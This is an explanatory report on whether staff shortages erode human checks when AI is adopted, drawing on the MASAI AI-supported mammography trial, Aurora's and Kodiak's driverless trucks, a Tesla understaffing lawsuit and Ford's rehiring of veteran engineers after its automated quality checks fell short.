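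European guidelines recommend double reading, but it takes a lot of specialists' time. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries find it hard to sustain because they have too few experienced breast radiologists and too many images. This is evidence of a shortage in the field, but it doesn't show how many posts were vacant at the Swedish clinics that tested AI.

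In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, led from Lund University, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial AI system scored each woman's mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

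AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to The ASCO Post. At that rate, a clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would need about 22,400 readings instead of 40,000, which implies that roughly one woman in eight would still get a second reading.

The trial mainly tested whether this arrangement would miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* with interval cancer rates from HealthDay (2026).

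| Per 1,000 women | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80% | 74% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than double reading. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but chance could easily produce that difference, which amounts to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. The study was designed to show only that AI support was not worse than double reading by more than a fixed margin, and it did.

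Radiologists achieved the higher detection rate without calling back many more healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The clinics had called back 2.2% of women with AI support and 2.0% without it.

It is unclear whether all the extra cancers needed treatment. For every 1,000 women, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers but was followed by only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Without AI support, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. The next screening would have caught some of them at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

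Most women in this trial lost a second person's sign-off, the safeguard that firms short of skilled time are likely to drop first. Instead, the researchers used the AI's score to decide where a second radiologist would be most useful, and they measured missed cancers before recommending the method. The trial does not show how much the AI contributed, because it had no group in which only one radiologist read the scans without AI. It also can't rule out that radiologists will rely on the AI more heavily after years of using it.

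Gommers and colleagues, who had public and charitable funding, conclude that clinics may consider adopting the method. ecancer reports that they see a particular case for it where health workers are scarce. AJMC quotes Gommers as suggesting that radiologists could use the time they save for other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. A clinic without enough staff for double reading may have to choose between AI support and a single unaided reader, so the method could be more useful there than the trial suggests.

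### Driverless freight in Texas

Whether truck drivers are scarce in the United States is disputed. Paxton (2026) writes in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that drivers are becoming harder to hire despite good wages, because the hours are long, the work is hard and qualifying is expensive. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has mentioned staffing challenges on its ten-hour route to El Paso, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

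Both accounts would count as a shortage under EU-OSHA's definition, even if the country has plenty of licensed drivers who have left for easier work. Aurora has an interest in emphasising the shortage because it sells an alternative to drivers. Carriers might want its trucks even without a shortage, since a driverless truck can run around the clock.

Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. On some trips an observer rode in the back of the cab. *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company moved the observer into the driver's seat less than three weeks after the launch. PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for the change. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), explained that the request concerned certain prototype parts, and maintained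 that Aurora's 2.7 million tests had shown that nobody needed to sit in the driver's seat.

It is unclear whether the observer was a safeguard. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed, but Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle and that the software would pull over by itself if necessary. PACCAR had put back a human check on the driving if Insurance Journal is right, whereas on Urmson's account the observer was there for other purposes and the change of seat mattered mainly for appearances. An Aurora spokesperson also said that observers could sit in any seat because they did not interact with the truck while it drove itself (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*).

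In July 2026, Aurora introduced new trucks with nobody behind the wheel. A roadside assistance worker may ride in the back on some trips but does not supervise the driving. Aurora plans to have 200 of them by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). International makes the trucks, so their launch does not show whether PACCAR, another manufacturer, was right to worry about its own prototypes.

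Before the launch, Aurora completed what it calls a safety case, a body of evidence that the truck is acceptably safe on public roads. An outside firm, Edge Case, reviewed it and, according to Aurora, found it well structured and in line with good practice. This is some evidence that oversight was ready, although Aurora is describing a review of its own product.

Aurora's road record provides less evidence. Its software had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Even if there had been no serious crashes over that distance, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the serious crash rate was no higher than one per 147,000 miles. Human drivers have fatal crashes far less often than that. The mileage alone therefore cannot show that the trucks are as safe as human drivers, so the case for an empty cab has to rest mainly on tests.

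With an observer in every cab, Aurora's 200 trucks would need 200 people on each shift, so a carrier that cannot find drivers would be little better off unless observers were easier to find. A real driver shortage would therefore add to the pressure to remove the observers. But neither change at Aurora appears to have been related to hiring. The observer moved to the front because of prototype parts, and the front seats were empty again when Aurora launched trucks from another manufacturer.

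Kodiak, a competitor, still had an observer in its trucks on the Dallas–Houston route in September 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that the trucks were completing the trip without the observer taking control, and that Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. Keeping someone in the cab until the trucks no longer need help is sensible. A target date becomes a problem only if the company keeps to it when the trucks are not ready.

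In California, companies also need state permits to test self-driving trucks. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first of these permits in August 2026. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to have the rules behind the permits repealed. Kodiak's first California freight runs, which carry produce between Fresno and Los Angeles, have a safety driver behind the wheel. The same company can thus be close to running trucks without a driver in one state and far from it in another, even if drivers are equally hard to hire in both.

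### Tesla's robotaxi tests in Houston

A lawsuit against Tesla bears more directly on whether a lack of staff weakens oversight. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a former operational manager in Tesla's self-driving test programme sued the company for wrongful dismissal in a federal court in Houston. The manager alleges that the programme was severely understaffed and that this created hazards.

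This is one side's claim in a dispute over a dismissal, so it is weak evidence. Even if a court found that the team was too small, that would not show that workers were scarce. Tesla might have failed to fill advertised posts, or it might have chosen a small team to save money.

If job advertisements showed that Tesla had kept testing jobs open for months at good pay, the shortage would look real. Staff rotas and incident logs could then show whether the company ran fewer tests while the jobs were empty or ran the same number with fewer people watching. Only the second would support the claim that scarcity reduces checking.

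### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford largely caused its own shortage of experienced checkers. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the loss of expertise to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) adds that the company has shed about 5,300 salaried posts since 2020, and that Charles Poon, Ford's vice-president of hardware engineering, was vague about why the experienced engineers had left.

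Ford does have trouble hiring technicians. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, has said that its dealerships need 6,000 of them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). But a technician who repairs cars can't replace an engineer who checks designs, so that shortage does not explain what went wrong with quality control.

Ford handed part of its search for defects to automated systems. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said that the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Poon said that Ford had mistakenly thought that giving an AI its design requirements would be enough to get a high-quality product, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*. The engineers had left before they could pass on what they knew, so Ford lost people who might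 have caught the AI's mistakes and could have improved it.

Expensive defects followed. In 2023, Ford lost $1 billion when hundreds of faults in its redesigned Super Duty truck forced it to slow production and inspect finished vehicles by hand. By mid-2024, recalls were costing $4.8 billion a year. In 2025, Ford issued 152 recalls, a record for any carmaker (Wehner and Genovese, 2025, *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*).

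AI is not to blame for all of this. Ford (2026) also points to the disruption of the pandemic, remote work and vehicles that had become much more dependent on software. Some recalls may also involve cars that engineers designed before the job cuts. Poon and Galhotra's admissions are still good evidence that Ford trusted automated checks too much, because managers have little reason to invent their own mistakes.

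Ford then added about 350 experienced specialists over three years. Only some were former employees, although headlines described them as rehired. Others came from suppliers and other carmakers. The number also includes internal promotions, as a statement reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* makes clear.

The specialists run compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools. During testing, they found that part of the manual tailgate closure on a new version of the Explorer did not work. Ford has also freed them from daily production schedules. That matters because reviewers with production targets can fall behind on them when they stop to look for faults. American metal mines faced a similar conflict when prices rose, and their safety suffered.

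Ford also kept the AI. More than 1,000 cameras at 33 plants inspect hose and electrical connections, among other things. When the system finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who corrects it before the part moves down the line. Workers spend time only where the system has found a fault, but this works only if it misses few, so Ford also needs people who can tell when the system is wrong.

Quality seems to have improved. Ford went from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power Initial Quality Study, which counts problems that owners report in the first 90 days. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before (about 21%).

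The specialists probably deserve only part of the credit. Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, involved suppliers earlier, set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests. It attributes its largest improvement, in infotainment, to better software. Recalls remain high, with 51 by late June 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Galhotra argues that recalls lag behind improvements in design, which is plausible, but it also means that it is too early to judge the new reviews by recall numbers.

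Ford needed three years to bring in 350 experienced people, even though it could promote them or hire them from suppliers, competitors and its own former staff. An employer in a field with a real shortage would lack that advantage. A clinic that let its second readers go, for example, might find no radiologists to hire when it wanted them back.
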